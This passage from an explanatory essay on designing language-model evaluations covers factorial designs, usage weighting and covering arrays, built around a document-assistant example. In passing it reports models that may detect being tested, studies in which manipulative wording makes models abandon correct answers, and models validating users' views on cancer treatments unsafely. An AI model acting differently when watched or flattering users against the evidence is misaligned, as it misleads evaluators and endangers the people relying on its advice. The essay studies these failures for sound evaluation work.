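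They then adapted the list to 2,697 real questions sent to an online medical service. In 99.6% of these, the writer was the patient or someone close to the patient. Exam questions describe the patient in the third person, so a benchmark built from them fixes this factor at a level that rarely occurs in the real questions. In the trial run, rewriting exam questions in the first person only moved accuracy from 59.9% to 59.6%, but an evaluator would have to run the comparison to know that the mismatch had little effect on the average.

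A factor's importance also depends on which response is measured. When Li and colleagues rewrote patients' questions in neutral clinical language, five newer and older models proposed a higher share of plausible diagnoses but missed more of the dangerous ones. An evaluator who screened factors by plausibility alone would have seen only the improvement. Screening should use every response that matters to the decision.

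An evaluator who leaves a factor out of the design still needs to either hold it constant, which narrows the claim to that level, or let it vary and record it. Li and colleagues, for example, recorded whether a patient had left out test results or the history of the symptoms, but their rewriting did not change either one. Evaluators can't control some other conditions, such as whether the provider updates the model unannounced or whether the model detects that it is being tested. With a dated log of model versions, settings and full outputs, someone can at least look for the effects of these conditions later.

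### Levels and impossible combinations

Levels have to be specific enough for another evaluator to reproduce. "Long conversation" could mean five questions or fifty, while "the tenth question in a conversation" is much less ambiguous. Two levels can show that a factor matters, but not where performance changes between them. They should be far enough apart to reveal an effect and still fall within real use.

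Some combinations of levels cannot exist. O'Brien's table lists file type and machine readability separately, but a plain text file cannot be a poor scan. Likewise, an answer that is not in the collection cannot draw on three documents. The evaluator can exclude such combinations or merge the two factors into one. Merging is simpler when the design requires every combination, so the document assistant will have a single factor for readability.

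A combination that merely seems unlikely should stay in the design. In the earlier example, Portuguese questions about long documents made up only 5% of use, but they were the assistant's one serious weakness.

### What agents add

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified each one's assumptions about the system under test. Their analysis suggests at least four further factors for agents: the tools available, the length of the task, the contents of the agent's memory, and the other agents to which it can delegate work. Their argument is mainly logical, since they ran no tests of their own.

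Task length has an especially large effect on the size of the space because the whole sequence of steps matters, not only the final output. An agent with three options at each step has 243 possible paths through a five-step task and 59,049 through a ten-step task. The evaluator sets the task length but does not control which path the agent takes.

Agents also choose some of their own inputs. Richard and colleagues describe a naval system that decides which ships and sensors to query. If testers change one condition and the system responds by consulting different sources, both changes can affect the results. The same would happen if the document assistant ran different searches for Portuguese questions. This may not matter for a release decision, because real users would also get the combined effect. A developer who wants to know whether the searching or the answering is at fault needs a second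 test that supplies the same passages in both languages.

An agent with a month of accumulated notes may act differently from the one the evaluator tested, even if its software has not changed. The evaluator can restore the same saved memory before each trial and compare an empty memory with a full one. Tools or helper agents added after release create levels that the original test did not include.

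### The document assistant in seven factors

The developer of the document assistant chooses seven factors with two levels each, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The minus sign marks the ordinary level. The last column is the developer's estimate of how often the other level occurs.

| Factor | Level − | Level + | Share of use at + |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. User expertise | Specialist in the subject | New employee | 40% |
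| B. False premise in the prompt | None | One false statement | 10% |
| C. Answer present in the documents | Present | Absent | 15% |
| D. Document readability | Digital text | Poor scan | 20% |
| E. Conversation length | First question | Tenth question | 25% |
| F. Language | English | Portuguese | 20% |
| G. Tool access | Receives passages from one fixed search | Can also run its own searches of the documents | 50% |

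The response variable is whether the assistant fails. To succeed, the assistant must say when the answer is absent and point out any false premise in the prompt. For example, a user might wrongly assume that the travel policy covers spouses and ask for a meal limit that appears in no document. The assistant should then correct the assumption and say that it found no limit. Because an absent answer and a false premise can occur together, all 128 combinations of factor levels are possible.

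Document length varied in the earlier examples but is now fixed at 10 to 20 pages. This keeps the design to seven factors, but the results will not show how the model performs on 80-page contracts.

If the seven conditions occurred independently, the most ordinary combination would make up 11% of questions, and the combination with every factor at its plus level would make up about 1 in 33,000. A random sample of 400 real questions would contain, on average, fewer than two that combined a false premise, a poor scan and Portuguese, but an evaluator designing a test can include as many as they want.

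However, the conditions probably aren't independent. Portuguese questions and poor scans each make up 20% of use. If they were independent, 4% of questions would involve both, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on whether the company's old Portuguese contracts exist only as scans. Where possible, the developer has to count the combinations in real questions instead of multiplying the separate shares.

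### Weighting the combinations

To turn the results into an overall failure rate, the evaluator weights each combination by its share of expected use:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₂₈p₁₂₈

Here w is the share of use that falls in a combination, p is the failure rate in that combination, and the shares add up to 1. An evaluator who reports a plain average also weights the combinations, using whatever proportions the test set happens to have.

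Suppose one condition makes up 1% of use and fails 30% of the time, while everything else fails 2% of the time. The overall rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.28%. As in the two-factor example, a reader can't tell from the overall rate that there is a weak condition.

**Severity** can change how much a condition matters. Of 10,000 questions, 100 fall in the weak condition and produce 30 failures, while the other 9,900 produce 198. The weak condition accounts for 13% of all failures. If its questions concern emergency procedures and each wrong answer does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the condition accounts for 43% of the harm. If each does fifty times as much, it accounts for 88%. To include severity, the evaluator adds up w × p × s across combinations, where s is the average harm of a failure in each combination. Because s is a judgment, the evaluator should publish it and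 show how the result changes under other values.

In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic uses a similar calculation to estimate how much of an occupation Claude can perform. It weights the tasks Claude covers by Claude's success rate and each task's importance in the job.

**Hostile users** choose the condition themselves, so the usage shares are irrelevant. The relevant figure is the failure rate in the worst combination they can reach, which is 30% here if they can reach the weak condition. If they make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. An employee who can upload files can supply a poor scan or write a false premise, but may be unable to change the assistant's tools. The evaluator therefore needs to decide what an attacker controls before looking for the worst case. Li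 and colleagues also separate red-teaming from their study of routine use.

If the evaluator has estimated each combination separately, a change in the usage shares requires only new arithmetic and no further trials.

### What studies of real conversations can supply

The weights should come from real use, which several large studies published since 2025 have measured. Use looks more concentrated when the categories are broader. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of its index, sorted use into much narrower tasks, and the ten most common made up only 19% of use on Claude.ai. The two products have different users, but most of the gap probably comes from the width of the categories. A test suite could cover the three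 broad topics and still omit most of the narrower tasks.

The shares also change quickly. The top ten tasks on Claude.ai had accounted for 24% of traffic three months earlier, according to The Decoder. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use while writing fell from 36% to 24%. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), one category rose from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. That analysis uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who chose to use a special interface, so part of the rise may reflect who was using it. Usage weights need a date, and an evaluator should recalculate the result with older or newer shares to see whether the conclusion still holds.

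Global averages can also be wrong for a particular group. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Work accounted for 18.5% of the Indian conversations, compared with the 27% that OpenAI reported worldwide. The participants were paid online workers, many of them students, so they don't represent their countries. But their complete histories show that the weights can drift even when the users stay the same, which changing samples can't show. Among 449 long-term users, the share of conversations devoted mainly to expressing feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three.

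The same data show why it is risky to estimate how common a combination is by multiplying separate shares. In India, 89% of the conversations in which people mainly asked for a task to be done were in English, compared with 69% of those in which they mainly expressed themselves. An evaluator who assumed that language and purpose were independent would give too little weight to expressive conversations in Hindi and other non-English languages.

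Some evidence supports including user expertise as a factor. In Anthropic's March data, people who had used Claude for six months or longer succeeded more often, and PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the gap remained after controls for task, model, country and use case. Experience may not be the cause, since people who got poor answers may have stopped using the product. Still, the gap suggests that a test with only expert-written prompts could overstate how well the model works for newcomers.

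In Anthropic's data, coding work is also moving from the chat product to the programming interface, which other software uses to call the model. An evaluator who looked only at chat logs would see coding decline and might give it too little weight. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports the two channels separately.

Most of these studies classify conversations by topic and purpose, which are only some of the conditions that affect performance. Anthropic (2026) covered more of them in its January edition, which also measured the user's skill, the complexity of the task and how much autonomy users gave Claude. The document assistant's developer cannot learn from any of these sources how many questions involve poor scans or false premises. For that, the developer needs a sample of the company's own questions, labeled by factor as Li and colleagues labeled the patients' questions.

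### A list that can never be complete

Language has no finite list of factors, whereas a factor such as altitude has a lowest and a highest value. Users can vary a question in ways that no tester has named, and they find uses that the developer did not foresee. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Mayer, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with traditional software, which developers build for specific functions. If the list of factors is open-ended, every coverage figure depends on which factors the evaluator chose.

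Adding factors can greatly reduce a suite's coverage even though its tests stay the same. A suite that tries all 128 combinations for the document assistant covers 100% of them. Adding a factor for whether the document contains tables doubles the number of combinations to 256, so the same suite covers at most half. Adding ten such factors instead of one would reduce its coverage to about 0.1%. If the added factors don't affect performance, the tests are as informative as before, but the evaluator cannot know that without testing some of those factors.

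Richard and colleagues take the objection further for agents. They argue that testing methods can work on an infinite space, but only if testers can divide it into groups where a sample represents the rest. In one of their scenarios, a system proposes moving two military units. One move is routine maintenance support, while the other leaves the main force unprotected just before an attack. A tester who classed both as "unit reassignment" and sampled only one could miss the dangerous case. Adding a factor for the unit's role would separate these two cases, but other important differences might remain within each group.

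Richard and colleagues reply with an example from automated driving, where engineers declare the roads, weather and speeds in which a car is supposed to work, sample scenarios from that domain, and claim coverage only of that domain. They think military planners could do something similar, though with more difficulty, because an adversary keeps trying to create conditions outside the declared domain. For the document assistant, the claim would cover seven named factors, 128 combinations and documents of 10 to 20 pages.

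This reply is convincing, though declaring the factors can't make the list complete. A benchmark with no declared factors has the same gaps, and they are harder to find. Once the developer publishes the seven factors, a colleague can criticize the coverage figure because the list omits tables, and the developer can add tables or explain why they don't matter.

Field data can then extend the list. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella first sorted their conversations into OpenAI's fixed set of 24 topics, then used software to group similar conversations without predefined topics. The second method revealed uses that the fixed set had included in broader topics. Urdu–English translation was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and religious questions formed a distinct theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. This method still depends on the researchers' choices, such as how they merged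 500 small groups into roughly 50 topics per country, and 5 to 9% of conversations fell outside those topics. It is better at finding new topics than at finding a condition such as a false premise, which can occur in any topic.

The document assistant's developer could review a random sample of real questions each month and look for any that the seven factors describe badly, especially among the failures. If reviewers find no unlisted condition in 300 questions, the developer can be 95% confident that such conditions make up less than about 1% of use, provided the reviewers would have recognized one. By the earlier calculation, 1% of use can cause most of the harm. The review also cannot reveal uses that have not begun or attacks that nobody has tried.

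The reply therefore works best for a product with known users and a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model can declare a space for medical questions or for coding, and test each one, but together those tests would not cover everything people will do with the model.

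## Factorial designs for finding which conditions change performance

The developer's seven factors make 128 combinations. How many to test, and which ones, depends on the goal. Here the developer wants to know which conditions raise the assistant's failure rate, and whether some do so only when they occur together.

### How a full factorial measures each effect

A full factorial design includes all 128 combinations. The developer codes each factor as −1 at its ordinary level and +1 at the other, and describes the failure rate y in a run as a sum:

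y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + (terms for three or more factors) + ε

Here xᵢ is the level of factor i, β₀ is the average over all combinations, and ε is chance variation. Terms with one x describe main effects, and terms with two describe interactions between pairs of factors. The product xᵢxⱼ is +1 when the two factors have the same sign and −1 otherwise.

The same subtraction gives every effect:

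effect = (average y in runs where the term is +1) − (average y in runs where it is −1)

The developer estimates the main effect of language (F) by comparing the 64 Portuguese runs with the 64 English ones. To estimate the interaction of language with tool access (FG), the developer uses the same 128 runs but compares the 64 in which F and G have the same sign with the 64 in which their signs differ. Each coefficient β is half the corresponding effect, because −1 and +1 are two units apart.

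In the first example of language and document length, this formula gives an interaction of 16 − 2 = 14 points, half the 28 points given earlier. Halving puts interactions on the same scale as main effects and gives them the same standard error.

The 128 runs are enough to estimate 128 coefficients: the average, 7 main effects, 21 two-factor interactions and 99 interactions among three or more factors. Few developers would know how to use a five-factor interaction. DOT&E's *Common Test Designs* recommends full factorials for roughly three to five factors and describes them as more than a test needs when there are many factors.

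### Testing only a fraction of the combinations

A fractional factorial design is a balanced subset of the full design. To build a half fraction, the developer writes out the 64 combinations of factors A to F and sets G in each run to the product ABCDEF. The product of all seven factors is then +1 in every run. Statisticians call this the defining relation and write it as I = ABCDEFG, where I is a column of +1s.

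The defining relation shows which effects the developer cannot estimate separately. Multiplying both sides by an effect gives its alias, the effect that shares its estimate. Any letter that appears twice cancels because (±1)² = 1, so multiplying by FG gives FG = ABCDE. The estimate of the interaction between language and tool access (FG) therefore also includes the five-factor interaction ABCDE, and no analysis of these 64 runs can separate the two. This matters little if the five-factor interaction is close to zero.

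A design's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product in its defining relation. The table shows the highest resolution available for seven factors at each design size.

| Runs | Resolution | Main effects share estimates with | Two-factor interactions share estimates with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Full | Nothing | Nothing |
| 64 | VII | Six-factor interactions | Five-factor interactions |
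| 32 | IV | Interactions of three or more factors | In some cases, each other |
| 16 | IV | Interactions of three or more factors | Each other, in groups of three |
| 8 | III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects |

The eight-run design uses only 6.25% of the combinations, but MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* notes that two-factor interactions contaminate the main effects. In one version, the developer sets document readability (D) to the product of user expertise (A) and false premises (B). If new employees who state false premises get especially bad answers, poor scans will appear to be the cause. The developer could then pay for better scanning and see no improvement.

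A smaller fraction needs fewer runs, but it does not make each trial more informative. With 640 trials, the developer could put 5 in each of 128 runs, 20 in each of 32 or 80 in each of 8. All three plans compare 320 Portuguese trials with 320 English ones, so they estimate the effect of language about equally well. The smaller fraction saves the work of preparing more conditions, such as finding badly scanned Portuguese documents that lack the answer to a plausible question. When software can produce every combination automatically, for example by switching sentences in a prompt on and off, the full factorial takes little more work and has no aliases.

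### What the 32-run design cannot tell apart

Suppose the developer can prepare 32 conditions. The developer writes out all combinations of A to E and sets the last two factors with the rules F = ABCD and G = ABDE. These rules are the design's generators. They make ABCDF and ABDEG equal to +1 in every run, so the product of those two is also +1. In that product A, B and D cancel, leaving CEFG:

I = ABCDF = ABDEG = CEFG

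The shortest product has four letters, so the resolution is IV. Five of the 32 runs show the consequence.

| A | B | C | D | E | F = ABCD | G = ABDE | CE | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| + | − | − | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| − | − | + | − | − | − | + | − | − |
| − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| − | − | + | − | + | − | − | + | + |

The last two columns are identical here and in the other 27 runs. The columns for CF and EG are also identical, as are those for CG and EF. The other 15 two-factor interactions are not confounded with main effects or with each other.

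CE is the interaction between an absent answer and a long conversation. The assistant might be more likely to invent an answer after nine earlier questions. FG is the interaction between Portuguese and tool access, which would appear if the assistant wrote poor search queries in Portuguese. Suppose the failure rate averages 12% in the 16 runs where these columns are + and 6% in the other 16. The 6-point difference is the sum of the two interactions. It could come entirely from CE, entirely from FG, or from effects of 10 and −4 points. In the first case, the assistant's handling of long conversations needs work, and in the second, its search queries do. Repeating all 32 runs would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate the two interactions.

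*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemical experiment that tests four factors in eight runs, with the defining relation I = ABCD. As is standard in this design, the interaction of acid and catalyst concentration shares an estimate with the interaction of temperature and monomer concentration.

The developer can avoid part of the problem by choosing which factor gets which letter before testing. A, B and D do not appear in CEFG, so the design separates every two-factor interaction involving them from other two-factor interactions. Those letters are currently assigned to user expertise, false premises and readability. A developer who worries most about Portuguese should assign one of them to language instead.

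If the results are already in, four more runs can separate all three pairs. They need to be combinations in which CEFG is −1, which the first 32 runs never include. The developer can keep A, B and D at their ordinary levels, use questions whose answer is absent, and test:

- a first question in Portuguese, with the assistant running its own searches
- a tenth question in English, with its own searches
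- a tenth question in Portuguese, with the fixed search
- a first question in English, with the fixed search.

In these runs CE and FG have opposite signs, so the results give the difference between the two interactions. The developer can combine this difference with the sum from the first 32 runs to estimate each interaction separately. This works only if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. If each new run gets as many trials as an old one and the results vary equally in every run, the standard error of each estimate is about 1.8 times that of an interaction that was never aliased. A change in grading that shifted all four new runs equally would not bias the comparison.

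A more robust follow-up repeats all 32 runs with the level of C reversed. The combined 64 runs form a resolution V design with the defining relation I = ABDEG, so main effects and two-factor interactions are all separate from each other. Reversing all seven factors would not help, because CEFG has an even number of letters and its sign would stay the same.

The developer should also check which ordinary situations the fraction leaves out. These 32 runs omit the combination with every factor at its ordinary level, because the generators set F and G to + whenever A to E are all −. That combination makes up about 11% of use under the earlier assumption of independence. Using F = −ABCD and G = −ABDE instead includes it and leaves the same pairs of two-factor interactions confounded.

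### More levels and forbidden combinations

Standard fractional factorial designs require every factor to have the same small number of levels and every combination of levels to be possible. Real test plans often break both conditions. The developer might want to test six languages, four grades of document readability and three conversation lengths, while the company has no poor scans in two of the languages.

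In such cases, the developer can use an optimal design. They list the valid combinations, specify which effects the statistical model should include, and set the number of runs. Software starts from a trial selection and swaps runs in and out as long as the swaps improve a criterion, such as the average prediction variance. With 6, 4 and 3 levels there are 72 combinations before exclusions, and a model with all main effects and two-factor interactions has 42 coefficients, so the design needs at least 42 runs. The exclusions may also make some of those coefficients impossible to estimate.

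DOT&E recommends optimal designs for these situations but warns that the best design by one criterion may be poor by another (the "optimal design fallacy"). It advises testers to add runs beyond the minimum in case the assumed model is wrong. If that model includes only main effects, the runs the software selects may not reveal an interaction.

*TCARD*, the prompt experiment described earlier, required exactly three of the 15 instructions in every prompt. This rules out ordinary fractional factorial designs, which would switch on different numbers of instructions in different runs. Instead, the design software swapped instructions within prompts to try to make each instruction, and each pair of instructions, appear about equally often. But 21 prompts with three pairs each can include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. At least 42 pairs never appeared, so the analysis estimated only main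 effects.

The researchers compared nine such 21-run designs on the same small model. Their three tuned designs all identified two instructions as harmful: one to define variables and set up equations, and one to organize the information in a table. The researchers then built two prompts from each design's results, one with the three instructions that looked best and one with the three that looked worst, and tried them on new problems. The model solved about 83% of these problems with no added instructions. For eight of the nine designs, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The largest gain from a "best" prompt was only 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The "best" prompt from a design with 21 randomly chosen prompts gained 1.1 points, as much as the one from one of the tuned designs.

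The screening therefore reliably found large harmful effects, and nearly any choice of 21 prompts would have found them. The researchers favor their tuned designs because they also gave statistically significant estimates before the check on new problems, whereas the random design gave little reason to trust its ranking. This is a reasonable argument for balance, but the small gains are too uncertain to show that the tuned designs chose better prompts.

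### Two full factorials on language models

Two other studies from 2026 tested every combination of their factors, so they can show what a fraction would have missed.

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) varied three factors with two levels each. The treatment was standard or alternative, the user favored it or doubted it, and the model received five scripted questions either in one conversation or in five separate ones. The researchers planned 1,680 conversations with 14 models and 30 treatments, and analyzed the 1,272 in which no response failed or broke off. Another model judged whether the responses were unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations, combining the two conversation formats.

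| | User favors the treatment | User doubts the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Alternative treatment | 15.4% | 1.6% |

The main effects are modest. With the cells weighted equally, the rate is 4.6 points higher when the user favors the treatment and 2.6 points lower for alternative treatments. The interaction is larger than both together. The rate is 9.3 points higher when the user's opinion conflicts with the medical evidence, as it does when the user favors an alternative treatment or doubts a standard one. Someone who started from a user favoring a standard treatment and changed one factor at a time would predict a rate of 15.4 + 13.4 − 8.7 = 20.1% for a user who doubts an alternative treatment, but the actual rate was 1.6%.

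Kouzy and colleagues expected this and analyzed the conflict as a separate condition. If they had originally defined their factors as "type of treatment" and "conflict with the evidence", the same 9.3 points would have been a main effect. Whether main effects dominate depends partly on how the evaluator defines the factors, and someone who understands the likely cause of failure can often define them so that an interaction becomes a main effect.

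The study's results also show how aliasing can mislead. A half fraction, which tests only four of the eight combinations, could have changed the conversation format and the conflict with the evidence together, making their effects impossible to separate. One such half compares separate questions that conflict with the evidence (21.2% unsafe) with continuous conversations that agree with it (2.2%), so the 19-point gap combines both effects. The other half compares separate questions that agree (8.2%) with continuous conversations that conflict (8.1%), so neither condition would appear to matter. In the full design, each condition changes the rate by about 9.5 points on average.

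Whether two conditions interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Continuous conversation lowered the unsafe rate by 13.1 percentage points when the user's view conflicted with the evidence and by 6.0 points when it agreed. But it cut the odds (the chance of an unsafe result divided by the chance of a safe one) slightly less in the conflicting case, to about a third instead of a quarter. The researchers tested for an interaction on the odds scale and found no significant one. A developer who wants to know how many users will get unsafe advice needs the effects in percentage points.

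The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The judging model agreed with the final human classification in only 73% of 88 pilot conversations and tended to be lenient. The format effect may also be partly an artifact, because the separate questions included a line thanking the model for advice it had not given. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether manipulative wording makes models less truthful. They varied five factors. The first was whether the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to put accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were whether the user's message demanded obedience, insulted the model, made approval conditional on a pleasing answer, or told the model to accept the user's version of reality. The researchers tested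 all 32 combinations on six models with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. They measured accuracy and how often the model gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer.

They analyzed the results on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), with factors coded −1 and +1. The table lists three of the coefficients for giving in to a wrong answer.

| Model | Pleasing system prompt | "Accept my reality" | Interaction of the two |
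|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +1.13 | +2.34 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.59 | +0.10 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.35 | +0.25 | −0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.81 | +0.63 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.85 | +0.61 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.82 | +0.79 | −0.14 |

For GPT-5 and the three smaller Qwen models, the main effects are much larger than the interaction. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coefficient for the reality sentence is close to zero only because two opposite effects nearly cancel. The sentence made the model give in more often with the accuracy-first system prompt (0.10 + 0.54 = +0.64) and less often with the pleasing prompt (0.10 − 0.54 = −0.43 after rounding). An evaluator who screened by main effects would have dropped this factor for Gemini and missed the risk under the accuracy-first prompt.

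The direction of an effect also varied between models. Demanding obedience raised accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max but lowered it for the other four. The evaluator therefore can't safely assume that the factors important for one model are important for another, and a new version of the document assistant's model may need its own screening test.

The 32 combinations are enough to estimate every interaction, but An and colleagues included only four of the ten two-factor interactions in their analysis, those between the system prompt and each sentence. They left out interactions between two sentences, such as an insult combined with conditional approval, and all interactions among three or more factors. They assumed that these were unimportant, although they could have tested this with their own data.

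### Do a few simple effects dominate?

Every fractional factorial design assumes that a few main effects and simple interactions dominate, the same assumption behind DOT&E's preference for second-order models. DOT&E calls this sparsity of effects and bases it on long experience with physical systems. In *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* (2006), Xiang Li analyzed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure such patterns, including sparsity (few effects matter) and hierarchy (main effects tend to be larger than interactions). Patterns found across engineering experiments are a sensible starting point for a new machine, but they are weaker evidence about how a language model responds to wording.

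Effects can follow hierarchy without being sparse. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports an experiment that trained a small language model with 16 of the 32 combinations of five published improvements, a resolution V design, using two random seeds for each combination. The response was the model's error in predicting held-out text. The largest main effect was 0.098 and the largest two-factor contrast was 0.012, so hierarchy held well. Sparsity did not hold, because four of the five main effects and six of the ten two-factor contrasts exceeded the margin for chance variation.

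With only the first seed's 16 results, Sengupta had to estimate chance variation by a common method that assumes most effects are zero and treats their typical size as noise. This gave a standard deviation between runs of 0.020, compared with 0.0036 from the repeated runs. With the larger estimate, only three effects stood out. An evaluator who runs each condition once and assumes most effects are zero may therefore dismiss real effects as noise. Repeating the runs did not remove the aliases, so each two-factor contrast could still include a three-factor interaction.

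*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) appears to challenge the assumption more directly. Qin, Wang and colleagues gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each question, they masked every possible subset of its words, recorded how strongly the model favored the correct answer, and calculated the interactions among the words. This is a full factorial design in which each word is a factor, either present or masked. Interactions among many words changed more between formats than interactions among few words. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, most of its important interactions reversed or changed greatly in size.

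These results concern words within one question, so they do not show whether language, scan quality and conversation length interact in a test of the document assistant. The measure also divides the change in an interaction by its average size in the two formats. Any interaction that changes sign therefore gets the maximum score of 2, whether it moves from 0.9 to −0.9 or from 0.11 to −0.01. The arithmetic may also produce part of the pattern, because an interaction among ten words combines 1,024 measurements with alternating signs, and small changes in each can add up.

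The study partly supports sparsity in the size of interactions, since the largest 3 to 5% were enough to reproduce the models' outputs closely. Qin and colleagues also found that models with less stable interactions gave less consistent answers, but they did not measure how much accuracy depends on interactions of each order. Their findings are a reason to vary prompt formatting in a test, but not evidence that high-order interactions among test conditions cause many failures.

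The factorial studies are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Main effects dominated for only four of the six models in An and colleagues' comparison above. In the cancer study, an interaction was larger than the main effect of either factor involved. In Jadhav and colleagues' coding experiment, described earlier, the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 12 points in one model, while newer models showed no consistent pattern. Two-factor interactions are common enough that a resolution III design is risky for language models. None of these studies reports enough about three-factor interactions to show that evaluators can ignore them.

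The developer can check the assumption on the assistant itself by using the six contrasts in the 32-run design that contain only interactions of three or more factors. If these are as large as the two-factor interactions, the simple model is inadequate. The developer can also use the model to predict the failure rate in several untested combinations, then test them, including some in which CEFG is −1.

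Hierarchy also fails completely when a failure occurs only if k particular conditions are all present. If that combination adds δ points to the failure rate, then in a full factorial every main effect and every interaction among those k factors, including the highest-order one, has the same size, δ / 2ᵏ⁻¹. For an increase of 28 points, each effect is 14 points with two conditions, 7 with three and 1.75 with five, so with enough conditions each effect is small enough to be mistaken for noise.

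A fractional design may also omit the combination that fails. Suppose the assistant invents answers only when the answer is absent, the question is the first in a conversation, the language is English and the search is fixed. If the seven conditions are independent, this combination occurs in 4.5% of use. CEFG is −1 for this combination but +1 in all 32 runs, so none of them would reveal the failure.

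## Covering arrays for finding failures caused by combinations

Software testers care more about finding faults than about estimating effects, so they often use a covering array instead of a fractional factorial. A covering array of strength t is a set of runs in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. Testers call the method pairwise testing when t is 2. A pairwise array for the document assistant must include at least one Portuguese question about a poor scan, at least one English question about a poor scan, and so on for every pair of levels from two different factors.

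### Every pair in six runs

The matching measure is t-way coverage, the share of all valid combinations of levels of t factors that appear in a test set. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the test set D, Uᵗ is the set of all valid t-way combinations, and the bars denote the size of a set. With k factors at v levels each and no forbidden combinations, Uᵗ has C(k, t) × vᵗ members, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. The document assistant has 21 pairs of factors with four combinations of levels each, or 84 in total. The six runs below contain all 84.

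| Run | A. New employee | B. False premise | C. Answer absent | D. Poor scan | E. Tenth question | F. Portuguese | G. Own searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| 4 | − | − | + | + | + | − | + |
| 5 | + | − | + | − | − | + | + |
| 6 | − | + | − | + | + | + | + |

Run 1 has every factor at its ordinary level, so it covers the combination of two minus signs for every pair of factors. In the other five runs, each factor is at its plus level exactly three times, and no two factors have the same three runs. Any two different sets of three runs out of five overlap, so every pair of factors is at plus together in at least one run. Each set also contains a run that the other lacks, which covers the two combinations of one plus and one minus. There are ten possible sets of three runs, so the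 developer could add three more factors without adding a run.

Six runs chosen at random would have 82% two-way coverage on average, because each run misses a given pair of levels with probability 3/4 and all six miss it with probability (3/4)⁶, or 18%. The six runs in the table have 100% two-way coverage but 69% three-way coverage, since they contain 193 of the 280 combinations of three levels. Both sets of six contain under 5% of the 128 full combinations. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives t. Twelve well-chosen runs cover all 280 combinations of three levels, while twelve random ones cover about 80% on average.

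By luck, run 2 includes the hidden failure from the last section, an absent answer in a first English question with the fixed search. Six runs can contain at most six of the 16 level combinations of those four factors, and a pairwise array does not guarantee which ones.

Fractional factorials are covering arrays too. The eight-run design for seven factors contains every pair of levels twice, and the 32-run design contains every combination of three levels four times. That balance lets the developer separate effects, but a covering array need not be balanced, so it can use fewer runs. The saving is large when factors have many levels. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ possible settings. One software tool covers all pairs of values in 180 tests. Covering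 all combinations of four values would take about 20,000, because the number of tests needed to cover combinations of t factors with v levels each grows roughly as vᵗ, but only with the logarithm of the total number of factors.

### How many conditions a software fault needs

Pairwise testing is worthwhile only if few failures require three or more conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues gathered evidence on this for conventional software by counting how many conditions each known failure required. For example, a failure that occurs only when a microwave oven is set to high power and 20 minutes requires two.

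US regulators had records of 342 recalls of medical devices with software faults, and 109 of these had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the fault. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of these faults, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Pairwise tests did less well on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, finding over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a NASA data system and concluded that no failure in any of the software they reviewed needed more than four to six conditions.

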